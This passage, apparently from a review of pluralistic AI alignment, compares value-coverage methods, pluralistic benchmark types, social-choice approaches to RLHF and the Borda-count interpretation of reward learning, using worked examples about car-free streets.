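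Two newer systems replaced the community models. *Pluralistic Alignment for Healthcare* (Zhong, Shetty and colleagues, 2025) presents EthosAgents, in which a language model invents personas for each situation and comments in their roles. Each persona has a core value, an ethical framework and a stake in the outcome. VISPA (Zheng, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) selects the six most relevant values from a pool of 31. For each value, it adds a vector to the model's internal activations to push the text towards that value, producing six comments. A main model then summarises, selects or mixes, as before.

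The three studies used the same benchmark and report identical scores for plain questions, so their results fit in one table. It shows the percentage of relevant values that the responses covered:

| Main model | Instruction to be pluralistic | Modular Pluralism | EthosAgents | VISPA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 22.9 | 15.4 | 23.1 | 35.9 |
| Gemma 7B | 40.6 | 22.2 | 30.2 | 43.8 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 34.4 | 22.3 | 44.3 | 36.5 |
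| Llama 3 8B | 27.4 | 24.5 | 25.4 | 30.7 |
| Llama 2 13B | 33.0 | 14.8 | 22.3 | 35.3 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 29.4 | 25.1 | 42.7 | 37.9 |
| ChatGPT | 32.2 | 18.1 | 21.1 | 34.9 |

The papers on EthosAgents and VISPA did not compare their methods with the simple instruction, which is a strong baseline. EthosAgents does worse than the instruction on four of the seven models. VISPA does better on all seven, but by less than four points on five of them, and it has to generate six extra comments.

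The measure favours long responses because it checks each sentence separately for each value. With ChatGPT, the responses to the instruction averaged 11.6 sentences, while those from Modular Pluralism averaged 5.2. But length isn't the whole explanation, since human annotators and GPT-4 compared pairs of responses and found no clear advantage for Modular Pluralism either. Much of the coverage seems to be lost in the summary. Shetty and colleagues found that the six comments together covered 48% of the values, while the final responses covered 15% to 25%.

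Modular Pluralism also did poorly when other researchers repeated the kinds of test used in the original paper. That paper reported steering accuracies of 51% and 52% on its two steering tasks with Llama 2 13B. Zhong and colleagues measured 34.5% with the same model, but they used only the first 1,000 cases, which may account for some of the difference. They measured 37.7% for EthosAgents, and Zheng and colleagues later reported 37.3% for VISPA. With the newer base models that Kim and colleagues used, Modular Pluralism chose a group's most common answer 39% to 48% of the time, well below the rate for prompts that merely named the group. Perhaps a strong model answers better alone than with advice from a much weaker one, but that can't explain the health results, because most of those base models were the same as in the original study.

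### Stereotypes

Sorensen and colleagues warn that broad attributes can hide differences among the people they describe. The usual way of scoring steerability makes this worse, because a model gets credit for choosing a group's most common answer. On the street question, it would get full marks for answering B for every resident with limited mobility, although 45% of them disagree.

Wu and Bodhwani point out that a model can also exaggerate a real difference between groups. In the example, 55% of residents with limited mobility favour B, compared with about 33% of other residents. A model that answered B 95% of the time for the first group and 10% for the second would correctly show which group likes exemptions more, but its figure would be far too high for the first group and far too low for the second.

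Comparing the model's whole distribution of answers with the group's would reveal both faults. Researchers can also test combinations of attributes, since a disabled driver and a disabled bus passenger may want different things from the same street. Wu and Bodhwani recommend using demographic attributes to define and check a population, without assuming that its members share a viewpoint. Asking an individual user for her priorities is safer than inferring them from a group. VALUEFLOW's results give this some support, but its profiles were averages over groups.

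### Who decides which perspectives are allowed

Sorensen and colleagues accept that developers may want to exclude some attributes, such as hateful ones, and that choosing which to exclude can be as subjective as deciding which answers are reasonable. Feng and colleagues raise the same problem for their system, since a hateful community could train a model on its own posts and add it to the system.

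Allowing a perspective in a steerable model affects only the users who ask for it, whereas an Overton window determines what everyone sees. This is a reason to permit a wide range of perspectives, but not an unlimited one, because a user can publish or act on what the model writes. Some developers may already have set limits through safety training. When a model won't argue against benevolence, outsiders can't easily tell whether its developer intended this or the model is poor at adopting requested perspectives. A published list of permitted attributes would help.

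### Narrowing what a user sees

Steering can reduce the exposure to diverse ideas that Sorensen and colleagues want pluralism to encourage. For example, a driver whose assistant always argues from a driver's priorities may never read a good case for closing a street to cars.

A user who requests one perspective can request another, and a developer could show the range of views before offering to argue for one. These protections against narrowing the range of views a user sees are weaker for systems like PAL, which infer preferences from past choices. Users who never asked for a perspective may not know they are getting one, and a system that selects what they already like isn't designed to offer anything else. Developers could make such steering visible and let users turn it off. The studies of PAL and VALUEFLOW measured accuracy and control, so they don't show how much narrowing occurs in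 practice.

### Fitting one user and representing a population

Wu and Bodhwani treat personalisation as related to pluralistic alignment but not part of it, because serving individuals well does not show that a system represents a population. Suppose an assistant gives each user exactly the answer that user prefers, and 70% of its users favour A because the assistant is popular with cyclists. Every user is satisfied, but a council that treated the assistant's answers as a survey would overestimate support for A by 25 points.

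As with distributional pluralism, an average can hide a group that the system serves poorly. If a reward model predicts 95% of choices correctly for nine in ten users but only 50%, the level of chance, for the rest, its average accuracy is still 90.5%. The users it serves poorly may be those whose views are furthest from the prototypes.

Personalisation also does not settle decisions that people have to share. Each resident's assistant can produce arguments for the street policy that resident prefers, but the city still has to choose one.

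## How pluralism is scored: three kinds of benchmark

In *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment*, Sorensen and colleagues call most benchmarks monistic because those benchmarks judge models on a single objective. The paper defines three kinds of pluralistic benchmark, all of which measure several objectives separately. A multi-objective benchmark reports every score. A trade-off steerable benchmark tests whether a model can change its priorities on request. A jury-pluralistic benchmark scores responses by how much each member of a group values them. Later work cites these three kinds less often than the three forms of pluralistic model.

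### Multi-objective benchmarks

Each objective o gives a model M a number, such as its accuracy on a test or its average score from a reward model. Model M₁ is a Pareto improvement on M₂ if

oᵢ(M₁) ≥ oᵢ(M₂) for every objective i, and oⱼ(M₁) > oⱼ(M₂) for at least one objective j

The top of the leaderboard is the set of models on which no other model is a Pareto improvement. Anyone who wants a single winner has to choose a commensurating function, which combines the objectives into one score:

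f(M) = f(o₁(M), …, oₙ(M))

The simplest choice is a weighted sum. Since the benchmark still publishes every score, people with other priorities can apply their own weights.

The top set can be large. Gordienko, Jansen and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Arrow*, give an example from HELM, a suite of tests that records several metrics for each model. These are the results of three older models on questions about formal logic, where a lower time or length is better:

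| Model | Accuracy | Time (seconds) | Length (bytes) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.65 | 0.49 | 1.17 |
| Qwen1.5 | 0.49 | 0.32 | 2.00 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.40 | 0.41 | 1.00 |

No model is a Pareto improvement on another, so all three tie for first. Comparing each pair by which model wins on more metrics doesn't break the tie, because the results form a majority cycle. GPT-4 beats Qwen1.5 on accuracy and length, Qwen1.5 beats GPT-3.5 on accuracy and time, and GPT-3.5 beats GPT-4 on time and length.

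Gordienko and colleagues found cycles in 51 of the 57 subjects that this part of HELM covers. Because they were searching for cycles, this result shows that cycles can arise in almost any subject, not that most comparisons contain one. In 41% of the combinations of models and metrics they examined, the metrics' rankings fitted along a single line in every subject, which rules out cycles.

Averaging each model's ranks avoids cycles but, like the Borda count, depends on irrelevant alternatives. When researchers ranked 15 models on world history questions, Claude 3 Opus placed above GPT-3.5. When they added Llama 2, GPT-3.5 moved ahead, although the results for GPT-3.5 and Claude 3 Opus had not changed. They found such reversals in 44 subjects.

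Pareto comparisons avoid both problems, because they depend only on the scores of the two models being compared and cannot form a cycle. But they never rank a model below one that it beats on any objective. A model that is the fastest by a hundredth of a second therefore stays at the top even if it is the worst at everything else. Each added metric gives more models a way to stay there, so someone choosing a model for a particular job will usually need to weight the metrics.

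### Trade-off steerable benchmarks

A multi-objective benchmark treats a model as fixed. A trade-off steerable benchmark instead starts with a set F of commensurating functions, for example one that puts most weight on helpfulness and another that puts most weight on harmlessness. Write M_f for the model when steered towards f. The model is steerable to F if, for every f and f′ in F,

f(M_f) ≥ f(M_f′)

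In other words, no other setting of the model does better by the standard of f than the setting meant for f. Sorensen and colleagues suggest the following score:

Σ f(M_f), summed over every f in F

Suppose that one function weights helpfulness at 0.8 and harmlessness at 0.2, and the other reverses the weights. A model that can move between scores of (0.9, 0.5) and (0.5, 0.9) gets 0.82 from each function, or 1.64 in total. A model that stays at (0.7, 0.7) whatever the request gets 1.40. But a stronger model that stays at (0.85, 0.85) gets 1.70, the highest total, without being steerable at all. It even satisfies the definition, because all its settings are the same, so the inequality holds as an equality. The sum is a useful measure of how well a model serves various priorities, but it can't show that the model responds to them.

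Sorensen and colleagues also mention hypervolume, a related measure with the same weakness. With two objectives, it is the area of all the score pairs that at least one of the model's settings equals or exceeds. Measured from zero, it is 0.65 for the steerable model in the example and 0.72 for the strong rigid one. *Bayesian Preference Learning for Test-Time Steerable Reward Models* (2026) reports hypervolume together with the full trade-off curve, which does show movement. As users gave its reward model a higher share of examples that favoured answering over refusing, the model became more accurate about when to answer and less accurate about when to refuse.

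Another solution is to measure responsiveness directly. *One Model for All* (2026) asks a single model for 11 different weightings of harmlessness, helpfulness and humour, then computes Kendall's tau, a rank correlation, between the requested weights and the scores achieved. A model that doesn't adjust to the requested weights would get no credit, but a poor model could do well if its scores rise and fall in the right order, so a benchmark needs both kinds of score.

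Sorensen and colleagues knew of no standard trade-off steerable benchmark for language models in 2024, and later studies have assembled their own tests. In *Which Objectives Need a Dial?*, Tsoi and Dönmez (2026) trained a separate model for each of several weightings of helpfulness and a second objective. In their human-rated data, one response was more helpful and the other more correct in only 3% of pairs. Training improved both helpfulness and correctness at every weighting, so users would gain little from being able to adjust the balance between them. Helpfulness and brevity conflicted in 77% of pairs, and changing their weighting traded one for the other.

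In data rated by GPT-4, helpfulness rarely conflicted with honesty, truthfulness or instruction-following (16% to 19% of pairs), yet every trained model scored worse on the second objective than the model it started from. The trained models wrote long, repetitive answers, some averaging about 970 words. When Tsoi and Dönmez restricted repetition, answers became 59% shorter on average and scores on both objectives rose by 0.10 to 0.15. The same reward model scored both versions, so the experiment can't show whether the answers improved or the reward model simply gives repetitive text lower scores. Under either explanation, the apparent conflict between values came at least partly from how the models generated text.

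Many value pluralists hold that values are incommensurable, so no amount of one makes up for a loss of another. Sorensen and colleagues accept that trade-off steerable benchmarks, and most of machine learning, are incompatible with this view.

### Jury-pluralistic benchmarks

A jury-pluralistic benchmark begins with the people whom a developer wants to represent. Each juror jᵢ gives a response y to a query x a number, called a utility, and a welfare function w combines the utilities:

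w(x, y) = w(j₁(x, y), …, jₙ(x, y))

*Jury Learning* trained a model to predict each annotator's judgments, and a benchmark can use such predictions. Sorensen and colleagues say people should ideally validate the results, and warn that estimating each juror's utilities may take a lot of data.

A jury benchmark is mathematically a multi-objective problem with one objective per person, as *Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning* (2024) points out, but it also includes a welfare function. An Overton-pluralistic response or a Pareto set can leave a disagreement unresolved, whereas a jury score requires somebody to choose a rule for combining the jurors' interests.

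Sorensen and colleagues suggest a family of rules with one adjustable number, α, which sets how strongly the rule opposes inequality. For utilities u₁ to uₙ,

w_α = [(u₁^(1−α) + … + uₙ^(1−α)) / n]^(1/(1−α)) if α ≥ 0 and α ≠ 1

w₁ = (u₁ × … × uₙ)^(1/n)

At α = 0 this is the average utility, which is the utilitarian rule. At α = 1 it is the geometric mean, known as Nash welfare. As α grows without limit it approaches the lowest utility, the rule associated with John Rawls, which scores a response by its value to the worst-off person.

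Suppose a cyclist and a driver form a jury on the question of car-free streets. Response y recommends expanding them with exemptions, and response z recommends expanding them broadly.

| Response | Cyclist | Driver | α = 0 | α = 1 | Limit as α → ∞ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| y | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| z | 3 | 1 | 2 | 1.73 | 1 |

The responses tie on the average, and y wins under the other two rules. If the cyclist valued z at 4 instead of 3, z would win on the average by 2.5 to 2, tie with y at α = 1 and lose in the limit. A benchmark could therefore rank either response first, depending on which rule it uses, even if the jurors' values stay the same.

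This family of welfare functions comes from welfare economics by way of Bakker, Chadwick and colleagues (2022), in *Fine-tuning language models to find agreement among humans with diverse preferences*. They state that any welfare function satisfying six desirable axioms belongs to the family, but those axioms don't determine α. The notation also varies between papers. In *Provable Pluralistic Alignment* (2024), α = 1 gives the average, α = 0 gives Nash welfare and α → −∞ gives the minimum.

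### Comparing one person's utility with another's

All these rules assume that a 2 from the cyclist means the same as a 2 from the driver. The next table shows which response wins if the driver keeps the same preferences but reports them on a different scale:

| Driver's numbers | α = 0 | α = 1 | Limit as α → ∞ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 for y, 1 for z | Tie | y | y |
| Multiplied by 10 (20 and 10) | y | y | z |
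| Increased by 10 (12 and 11) | Tie | z | z |

The average depends on the size of the driver's units but not on where the scale starts. Nash welfare is the reverse, and the minimum depends on both. *Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning* cites work that recommends Nash welfare because it is unaffected by the scale of each person's utilities. This is an advantage, but Nash welfare still requires a zero point that means the same for everyone.

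Sorensen and colleagues acknowledge that reported values may not share a scale, and that a utilitarian rule can give fanatics too much influence. For example, a cyclist who reported 300 for z would decide the average alone. They also suggest counting the jurors whose utility exceeds a threshold, which limits the effect of extreme numbers. With a threshold of 1.5, y satisfies both jurors and z satisfies one. But the threshold has to represent the same level of satisfaction for each juror.

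The assumption that utilities are comparable between people matters because it is one of the ways around Arrow's theorem. Developers can't simply take such utilities from ordinary RLHF data, since pairwise choices reveal little about welfare.

Bakker and colleagues made the assumption explicitly and built a system on it at DeepMind. Groups of British participants wrote opinions on questions such as whether to lower speed limits. A language model drafted 16 statements that the group might agree on, and a reward model predicted each person's agreement from that person's written opinion. The system then chose the statement with the highest predicted welfare. When welfare was the average of the predicted agreement, participants preferred the system's best statement to the best opinion from the other participants 65% of the time. When the language model drafted a statement without seeing some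 members' opinions, those members agreed with it about half a point less on a seven-point scale.

Bakker and colleagues compared the average, Nash welfare and the minimum as rules for choosing statements, and found no reliable difference in average or lowest agreement. They suggest that statements chosen by the average already took minority views into account. The choice of rule may matter little when every candidate is an attempt at consensus, but it matters more when choosing between options like y and z, where one person's gain is another's loss.

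Their reward model also learned from pairs of statements rated by the same person. Adding 10 to every score it predicts for the driver would leave all those comparisons unchanged, so the training data do not determine where each person's scale starts. Such a shift does not change how statements rank by average score, but it can change how they rank by Nash welfare or by minimum score, so the experiment is a weaker test of those two rules.

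### Leaderboards without utilities

Some fairness requirements can be applied using only rankings. LMArena, a public site where users compare responses from two models, ranks all its models with a single Bradley–Terry score. *Pluralistic Leaderboards* (Haghtalab, Procaccia and colleagues, 2026) shows how this can hide differences between two populations ranking six models, a to f. In the first, 60% of users rank the models from a to f and 40% rank them in reverse. In the second, opinions are mixed in a way that produces the same pairwise results, but everyone's favourite is a, b or c. Bradley–Terry puts a, b and c on top in both cases. This suits the second population, but in the first, 40% of users like these three models least.

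Haghtalab and colleagues propose local stability, which requires that for every k, no more than 1/k of users prefer some lower-ranked model to all of the top k. The first population violates this at k = 3, since 40% of users, more than a third, prefer f to a, b and c. A leaderboard can detect the problem only by collecting several comparisons from each user. The proposed algorithm guarantees a top-k set only to within a factor of about 16, which is too loose to constrain a top ten. It did much better in experiments based on LMArena data.

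*Robust AI Evaluation through Maximal Lotteries* (Khalaf, Wang and colleagues, 2026) replaces the single ranking with a set of winning models, with safeguards against choosing ones that do badly for some users.

### What researchers have tested

No comparable count exists for the three kinds of benchmark, but Wu and Bodhwani counted tests of the three forms in work available by 14 October 2026. They collected 70 papers on pluralistic alignment and neighbouring topics, of which 29 met their criteria. A paper can test more than one form or use more than one kind of population, so the 29 papers produce 38 assignments:

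| Form | Whole population | Countries or regions | Subgroups | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overton | 4 | 0 | 0 | 4 |
| Steerable | 0 | 7 | 9 | 16 |
| Distributional | 3 | 10 | 5 | 18 |

To qualify, a paper had to test one of the forms against an identified human population. A paper that collected respondents' ages, for instance, counted as testing subgroups only if it evaluated the model on each age group. The rules exclude much of the research on steering, including PAL and VALUEFLOW, because individual users, inferred prototypes and abstract values are not identified human populations. They also exclude Spectrum Tuning and the Overton tests in *Modular Pluralism* and VITAL.

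Wu and Bodhwani classify only four papers as Overton, so each classification matters. One is OvertonBench. Another, by Yang and colleagues, compares models with human writers and describes its subject as distributional pluralism. Wu and Bodhwani classify it as Overton because it measures coverage rather than frequencies, but they mark the decision as borderline. They also include Fu and colleagues' training method, even though its reference perspectives are machine-written.

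The imbalance remains when only peer-reviewed papers are counted, with 2 Overton assignments, 10 steerable and 12 distributional. But each classification was made only once, with no second coder, and the collection does not cover the whole field. The totals count tests, not successes, so 18 distributional assignments do not mean that models match populations well. Surveys with published answers are easier to reuse than sets of reasonable views, which may explain part of the gap.

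The count excludes work aimed mainly at consensus, welfare or social choice, on the grounds that these aims need not preserve the full range of disagreement. The 29 papers therefore do not include the one on DeepMind's consensus system, and the totals cannot be used to estimate how often researchers have scored models with a jury.

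## The social choice proposal made at the same conference

A jury-pluralistic benchmark needs a jury and a rule for combining the jurors' judgments, and Sorensen and colleagues leave both choices to whoever builds it. Conitzer and colleagues begin with those choices, arguing that a developer who receives conflicting feedback has to make a collective decision and should use the methods social choice theorists have developed for elections and committees.

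### The Berkeley workshop and its successors

The paper grew out of a three-day workshop at the University of California, Berkeley, in December 2023. The computer scientist Vincent Conitzer organised it with the philosopher Wesley Holliday and Jobst Heitzig of the Potsdam Institute for Climate Impact Research. The workshop's website, SC4AI, lists 27 participants, including nine of the paper's twelve authors. The twelve work in computer science, philosophy, mathematics and climate research. Two of them, Nathan Lambert and Hailey Schoelkopf, came from organisations that build open language models.

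Lambert described in his newsletter, Interconnects, how he got involved. He had worked on reward models for a long time without knowing that subfields of economics study how to combine preferences, and he went to Berkeley mainly to talk to some of the other guests. Questions he had treated as details of data collection, such as whether several people should label the same answer, turned out to have a long literature. This is only one person's account, but Lambert specializes in RLHF, so it supports the paper's claim that the two fields had had little contact.

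The organisers held further meetings in Santiago de Compostela in October 2024, Detroit in May 2025 and Paris in February 2026. Heitzig expected about 40 participants in Santiago (*Save the date 19+20 October*, 2024). The *Preliminary Programme* for Paris includes a talk by Alexandros Hollender and Sonja Kraiczy on what became *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules* (2026). That paper still cites the 2024 paper as an argument for viewing RLHF through social choice.

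### The case against improvising

The April 2024 preprint had a milder title, *Social Choice for AI Alignment*, but made the same argument that developers who know social choice theory can avoid "naïve mistakes and reinventing the wheel". One method it criticizes is Anthropic's constitutional AI, in which a model learns from the feedback of another model that applies a written list of principles. Anthropic's researchers had said they chose the original principles in a fairly ad hoc way, for research purposes.

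Conitzer and colleagues illustrate the kind of mistake they have in mind with three evaluators who agree that a model should give an output only if it is both safe and helpful:

| Evaluator | Safe? | Helpful? | Give the output? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Yes | No | No |
| 2 | No | Yes | No |
| 3 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

The majority's judgments are inconsistent even though each evaluator's are consistent. A developer who combines separate votes on safety and helpfulness will release the output, while one who asks the evaluators directly whether to release it will not. Social choice theorists have studied this problem for decades and have procedures for it, such as choosing the consistent set of judgments closest to the votes.

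The paper gives less evidence on whether such mistakes have harmed real AI systems. Its main evidence about RLHF itself is the proof by Siththaranjan and colleagues that reward learning can amount to a Borda count, a rule whose results can change when someone adds a near-copy of an existing answer. The rest is examples from voting theory and sketches of methods. *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* (2024), which describes a surge of papers on social choice and RLHF in early 2024, notes that the position papers among them contain no technical results.

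Conitzer and colleagues expect a principled method to be fairer, to win broader acceptance and to give more accurate answers on questions of fact. The gain in accuracy depends on people making different errors. If three evaluators are each right 70% of the time and err independently, their majority is right 78% of the time. But if all three rely on the same mistaken website, the majority is no more accurate than any one of them. Conitzer and colleagues recognise this difficulty elsewhere, when they ask whether evaluators who influence one another, or who have more experience, should all count equally.

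### Questions that come before the vote

In an election, the voters, ballots and candidates are already known. An AI developer has to decide what each of these will be, and Conitzer and colleagues think those decisions need as much care as the choice of voting rule.

Ideally, everyone the system will affect would give feedback. Since that is rarely feasible, a developer could draw a representative sample, as organisers of citizens' assemblies do, or let people elect representatives or delegate their say to someone they trust. Others would have to speak for small children and animals. Developers had mostly recruited evaluators through online labour platforms and contractors, which is convenient but gives no reason to think the evaluators resemble the people affected.

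The format of feedback should be natural for people to use, informative about their values and usable in training. Sorting answers alphabetically would be natural and usable but uninformative. Written comments are natural and informative but harder to use, so the paper suggests training a language model to convert them into ratings. People could then choose whether to comment, rank or rate.

The format also affects whether evaluators can gain by misreporting their opinions. Suppose three evaluators think a response deserves 3, 6 and 6 out of 10. The average is 5, but if the first evaluator reports 0, it falls to 4, which is closer to the 3 she wants. If the developer uses the median instead, the result is 6 however low her score is.

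The alternatives that people vote on could be defined in several ways. In ordinary RLHF, people choose between a few responses to one prompt. They could instead write their own preferred response, so that every possible text is a candidate. They could also vote on probability distributions over responses, although most people would find these hard to compare. In principle, they could even vote on the neural network's parameters, which the paper dismisses as unmanageable. None of the workable options determines how the model should respond to prompts nobody has voted on.

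### Aggregating before reward training

The first of the paper's two mechanisms is reinforcement learning from collective human feedback, or RLCHF. It leaves most of RLHF in place and adds an explicit voting rule. In the simpler version:

1. The developer collects prompts, each with several possible responses.
2. A jury ranks the responses to each prompt, where ordinary RLHF would often ask only one person.
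3. A voting rule combines the jurors' rankings into one collective ranking.
4. The reward model learns from the collective rankings, and the language model trains on its scores as usual.

Take a jury of 20 on the question of car-free streets, with the same first choices as the city's residents:

| Jurors | Ranking, best to worst |
|---|---|
| 9 | A (expand broadly), B (expand with exemptions), C (no change) |
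| 4 | B, A, C |
| 3 | B, C, A |
| 4 | C, B, A |

If the developer counts only first choices, A wins with 9 votes to B's 7 and C's 4. The Borda count puts B first, with 27 points to A's 22 and C's 11. The choice of rule would therefore determine which policy the model learns to favour. Ordinary RLHF applies such a rule implicitly, whereas here the developer has to choose one openly and critics can recount the votes.

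However, the collective ranking omits the margin. B beats A by 11 to 9 in this jury, but the ranking would also put B above A if the vote had been 20 to 0. Under the Bradley–Terry model, pooled comparisons between A and B alone would give B a lead of only about 0.2, which at least reflects the close vote. A reward model trained only on collective rankings can't distinguish a divided jury from a united one. The method makes aggregation more transparent, but it can discard information about disagreement even earlier than RLHF does.

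It is also expensive, since 20 jurors have to do the work of one. The paper's other version of RLCHF replaces most of that work with predictions. The developer trains a model ψ that takes a prompt x, a description f of an evaluator and a response y, and predicts that evaluator's rating. The developer then draws N descriptions that represent the affected population and combines the predicted ratings with a welfare function W:

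reward(x, y) = W(ψ(x, f₁, y), …, ψ(x, f_N, y))

W could be the average, for example, or the minimum. The language model then trains on this reward.

This version keeps information about how strong people's preferences are, but it requires ratings that are comparable between people. Like steering by broad attributes, it can also hide differences within a group, because ψ predicts the same rating for any two people with the same description.

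### Simulating the decision

The other mechanism has simulated evaluators choose a response instead of using a collective reward. For each training prompt, the system generates candidate responses, predicts how each simulated evaluator would rate them, and applies a voting rule to pick a winner. The language model then learns to imitate the winners. The voting rule could also pick several winners, and the system could merge three of them, for example, into a bulleted list of typical answers.

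In the most radical variant, developers skip this training and the system holds the vote each time a user asks a question. With 10 candidates and 100 simulated evaluators, it would need 1,000 predicted ratings before it could reply, but developers could change the jury or the voting rule without retraining the language model.

Rachel Freedman, who co-wrote the paper, later built a small version of this. *Adaptive Pluralistic Alignment* (Freedman, 2026) represents each juror's reward model as a weighted mixture of shared components, much as PAL represents users as mixtures of prototypes. A language model proposes varied answers, each juror's reward model ranks them, and the system returns the winner under instant runoff, which Freedman chose because near-copies of an answer can't split its support. When society's values change, the developer keeps the components and learns only the weights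 of new jurors, which takes far less data. She tested this on simulated annotators from the 16th, 20th and 21st centuries, assigning them different weights on values such as equality, authority and purity. Both the jury's composition and the voting rule could change the outcome substantially. Because she wrote the annotators' values herself, the test shows that the method works but not that it can follow real changes in opinion.

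In *Social Choice Foundations for Simulation-Augmented Generation*, Kraiczy, Milli and colleagues (2026) assume that a system has simulations of perhaps 1,000 people but can consult only about 10 of them before it answers. They ask how to choose those 10 so that every sizeable group has its share. In the idealised version of their method, each person gets one unit of money, and every selected response has the same price, set so that the selected responses together use up all the money. The system gradually lowers the rating that counts as approval and selects a response as soon as the people who approve of it can together afford it.

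With 20 residents and five places, each place costs four units. The nine residents who favour A can buy two places, the seven who favour B can buy one, and the four who favour C can buy one. The supporters of A and B have four units left between them, with which they can buy the last place once the standard has fallen far enough for them to approve of the same response. A language model would then combine the five responses into one answer, a step that Kraiczy and colleagues leave for future work.

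On political questions and personal dilemmas from Reddit, their practical version met its standard of proportional representation more often than random selection or ordinary clustering did. But they measured representation against the pool of simulated people, so if the simulations misrepresent a group, its views can be missing from the answer even when it receives its full share of places.

### How the two position papers compare

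The social choice paper also considers giving several answers, varying the answer and serving different groups differently, so it does not defend one answer for everybody. It reaches these options through decision rules, whereas Sorensen and colleagues define them as properties of a model's output.

The difference is clearest for lists. A multiwinner rule selects a fixed, usually small number of answers that best reflect what voters want, while an Overton-pluralistic response must include every reasonable answer. A view with 5% support but good evidence belongs in the Overton response, but might not make a three-answer list chosen by vote. However, the voting rule provides a way to decide what to leave out when space is short, which the Overton definition lacks.

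Conitzer and colleagues also suggest that a model might vary its answers to a controversial question, since any single answer will omit relevant considerations on one side. They would use a voting rule to set the probability of each answer. Distributional pluralism requires these probabilities to match the share of people who hold each view, but a voting rule need not produce that match. Some rules would give B every time because a majority prefers it to each alternative.

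The social choice proposal's counterpart to a steerable model is a set of separate AI systems. It compares this to a group of friends who split up because they can't agree on a restaurant. Each country could train a system on its own citizens' feedback, or a developer could collect everyone's feedback first and then group people with similar views. A group that felt badly served could also pool its resources and build its own system. A steerable model offers similar variety with less duplication, and it lets a person choose a perspective that differs from her group's.

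The paper acknowledges that separate systems have drawbacks. They could divide people unnecessarily, and some institutions can't split. If the US federal government adopted two systems, for example, it would in effect split the country. Systems with different goals may also come into conflict, so the paper suggests that it might be best to avoid having several with competing goals.

The two position papers have competing starting points, but neither disputes or cites the other. Both cite Mishra, Siththaranjan and colleagues, DeepMind's consensus system and an algorithm for selecting citizens' assemblies fairly. Lambert did recommend "A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment" in the issue of Interconnects that presented the social choice paper. He described it as a colleague's more technical treatment of similar questions and thought it easier to pursue within existing research on RLHF.

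Sorensen and colleagues provide definitions that a model can be tested against, and an experiment, but little guidance on choosing a jury or a welfare function. Conitzer and colleagues explain how to think about those choices and about people who misreport their preferences, but they don't recommend a rule or offer a test of whether the resulting model is pluralistic. Freedman cites both papers and suggests combining them by having the candidate answers cover the Overton window before the jury votes.

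### Where RLHF differs from an election

Voting theory was not designed for language models, and some of it does not transfer. Dai and Fleisig (2024), in *Mapping Social Choice Theory to RLHF*, set out the differences at about the same time:

| | Election | RLHF |
|---|---|---|
| Options | A fixed, finite list | Infinitely many possible prompts and responses |
| Voters | A fixed group, who often rank every option | A sample of evaluators, each of whom compares a few responses |
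| Result | One winner or several | A reward function that scores any response, including new ones |
| Usual test | Axioms, or the benefit to voters | Accuracy on new prompts and responses |

In the abstract of the workshop version, Dai and Fleisig say that because of these differences, well-known results do not immediately apply. They divide the reward model's problem into combining the views of people who disagree and generalising from the responses those people saw to ones they did not see. Voting theorists have concentrated on combining views, and RLHF researchers almost entirely on generalising.

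Some axioms therefore need rewriting. Dai and Fleisig describe each text by a list of features, a, and each person by a list of weights on those features, θ. The person's reward for the text is the weighted sum ⟨θ, a⟩. Their version of unanimity requires the reward function to score text a above text a′ by more than a margin ε whenever everyone in the population would. This covers people who gave no feedback and texts that nobody has rated, so it is much harder to guarantee than respecting unanimous ballots.

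Their version of the Condorcet condition is less successful. They describe it as capturing majority preference, but it is closer to a utilitarian condition, because it requires the reward function to favour a over a′ when a's average advantage across the population exceeds ε. An average can go against the majority. If two people prefer a by 1 point each and a third prefers a′ by 5, the average favours a′ by 1 point, although a would win the vote by two to one.

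Other axioms have no clear equivalent. A rule against ties and a requirement that a majority's first choice must win both matter little when the result is a score for every possible text. Dai and Fleisig are less worried than Conitzer and colleagues about dishonest feedback. They cite research on simpler classifiers in which about 10% of evaluators had to act together to change the result much. Both positions are reasonable, because one dishonest evaluator can move the average of three ratings, as in the example above, but those ratings are a tiny part of the data that trains a reward model.

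Dai and Fleisig put more weight on distortion, a measure of how much benefit a voting rule can lose because it uses only rankings. Suppose that the jury of 20 votes only on A and B. The 11 who prefer B value it at 6 and A at 5, while the nine who prefer A value it at 10 and B at 0. B wins with a total value of 66, but A would have given 145. Distortion is the worst such loss over all the values that fit the ballots. The idea suits RLHF in principle, because comparisons also don't record how much people care, but the worst case is hard to define when there are infinitely many possible texts and the answers are noisy. Dai and Fleisig suggest ways to adapt the idea but do not work them out.

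Their analysis also applies to the two mechanisms of Conitzer and colleagues. In one, a jury ranks a few responses to each training prompt. This is an ordinary election, so a voting rule that satisfies unanimity will respect every unanimous preference in those rankings. The reward model that learns from the results is not guaranteed to do the same. On a new prompt, it could score C above B even if every juror would have preferred B. The other mechanism avoids this problem by holding a vote when the system answers, so the rule applies directly to the responses the system is choosing between. But the ballots are predictions, so the rule respects people's unanimous preferences only as far as the system predicts them correctly.

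## What the axioms show about training on pooled preferences

Under idealised conditions, reward learning amounts to a Borda count, so researchers can check which of the Borda count's known weaknesses appear in RLHF. They can also check which new weaknesses appear because a neural network has to score even responses that nobody has compared.

### Why reward learning ranks responses by Borda score

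For a single prompt, the Borda score of a response y is the chance that a random person prefers it to a random competitor:

Borda(y) = average over z of P(y beats z)

P(y beats z) is the share of people who prefer y to z, and the competitors z come from the same distribution as the responses in the training comparisons. According to the theorem, Bradley–Terry training gives one response a higher reward than another exactly when its Borda score is higher. Halpern and colleagues trace the central equation to a paper on tournaments that Ernst Zermelo published in 1929. The theorem makes three main assumptions:

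- The developer knows P(y beats z) exactly for every pair, as if from unlimited comparisons.
- The reward model can give each response any score, whatever scores it gives the others.
- The two responses in a comparison are independent draws from the same distribution.

The proof is short. Training ends when no small change to any reward improves the fit. For the reward of y, this happens when

average over z of σ(r(y) − r(z)) = Borda(y)

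where σ(t) = 1/(1 + e^(−t)) is the Bradley–Terry chance of winning with a reward that is higher by t. The left side is how often the model predicts that y will win, so the prediction has to match how often y really wins. The left side is also the same function for every response, and it increases with r(y). A response with a higher Borda score must therefore have a higher reward.

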